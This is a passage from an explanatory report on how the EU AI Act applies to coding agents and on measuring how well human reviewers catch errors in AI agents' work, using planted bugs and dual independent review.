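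Ordinary coding tools mostly fall outside Article 14. Writing software isn't one of the eight areas, and under the amendment, a system meant only to assist users, automate work or improve efficiency has no safety function. An agent that fixes the shop's payment code is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk, even though its mistakes could cost customers money. By contrast, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system.

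Whether a tool counts as high-risk depends on what its provider says it is for. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. This could affect companies that sell one agent for both coding and office work. The European Commission also notes that a business that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, can take on the provider's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

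A weaker duty does cover businesses that use ordinary coding tools. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure their staff were AI-literate, but since the amendment they only have to take measures to support AI literacy. A short course might be enough to comply, but the older research gives little reason to expect a course alone to stop people from over-relying on AI.

### Measuring whether review works

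A company can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. A software team could add a realistic bug to each of 100 code changes and mix them into ordinary work over several months. If reviewers caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. If the team planted only 20 bugs and reviewers caught 12, the range would be about 36% to 81%. To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 40%, the team would need to plant about 100 bugs in each period it compares.

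Planted bugs should resemble the mistakes agents make. Bugs behind past incidents are a good source because they got past reviewers once, although they leave out the kinds nobody has found. Planting too many would make reviewers unusually alert. The team also needs software that removes every planted bug before release, or one will eventually reach customers.

Reviewers should know that some changes contain bugs planted as tests, but not which ones. If managers punish people who miss planted bugs, reviewers may focus on spotting the tests. The team should also count how often reviewers reject sound changes, since someone who rejects everything will catch every bug. It could then try remedies, for example by training a random half of its reviewers and comparing them with the other half.

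Teams can also estimate how many real faults they miss by having two people review the same changes separately. Suppose one finds 30 faults and the other finds 20, including 12 that both found. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's faults (12 of 30), so her 20 are probably about 40% of all the faults, which makes 50 in total. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain.

This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. For the testers and the automated check in Anthropic's experiment, it would be about 35 dangerous commands missed by both, when the real number was 110. The estimate should be better when the reviewers work in different ways.

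The council could similarly slip closed cases with known outcomes into the caseworker's queue, attach wrong recommendations to some of them and count how many she overturns. It could also have a second caseworker decide a random sample of current cases without seeing the AI's recommendations, count how often the two caseworkers disagree, and ask a senior colleague to judge which of them was right.
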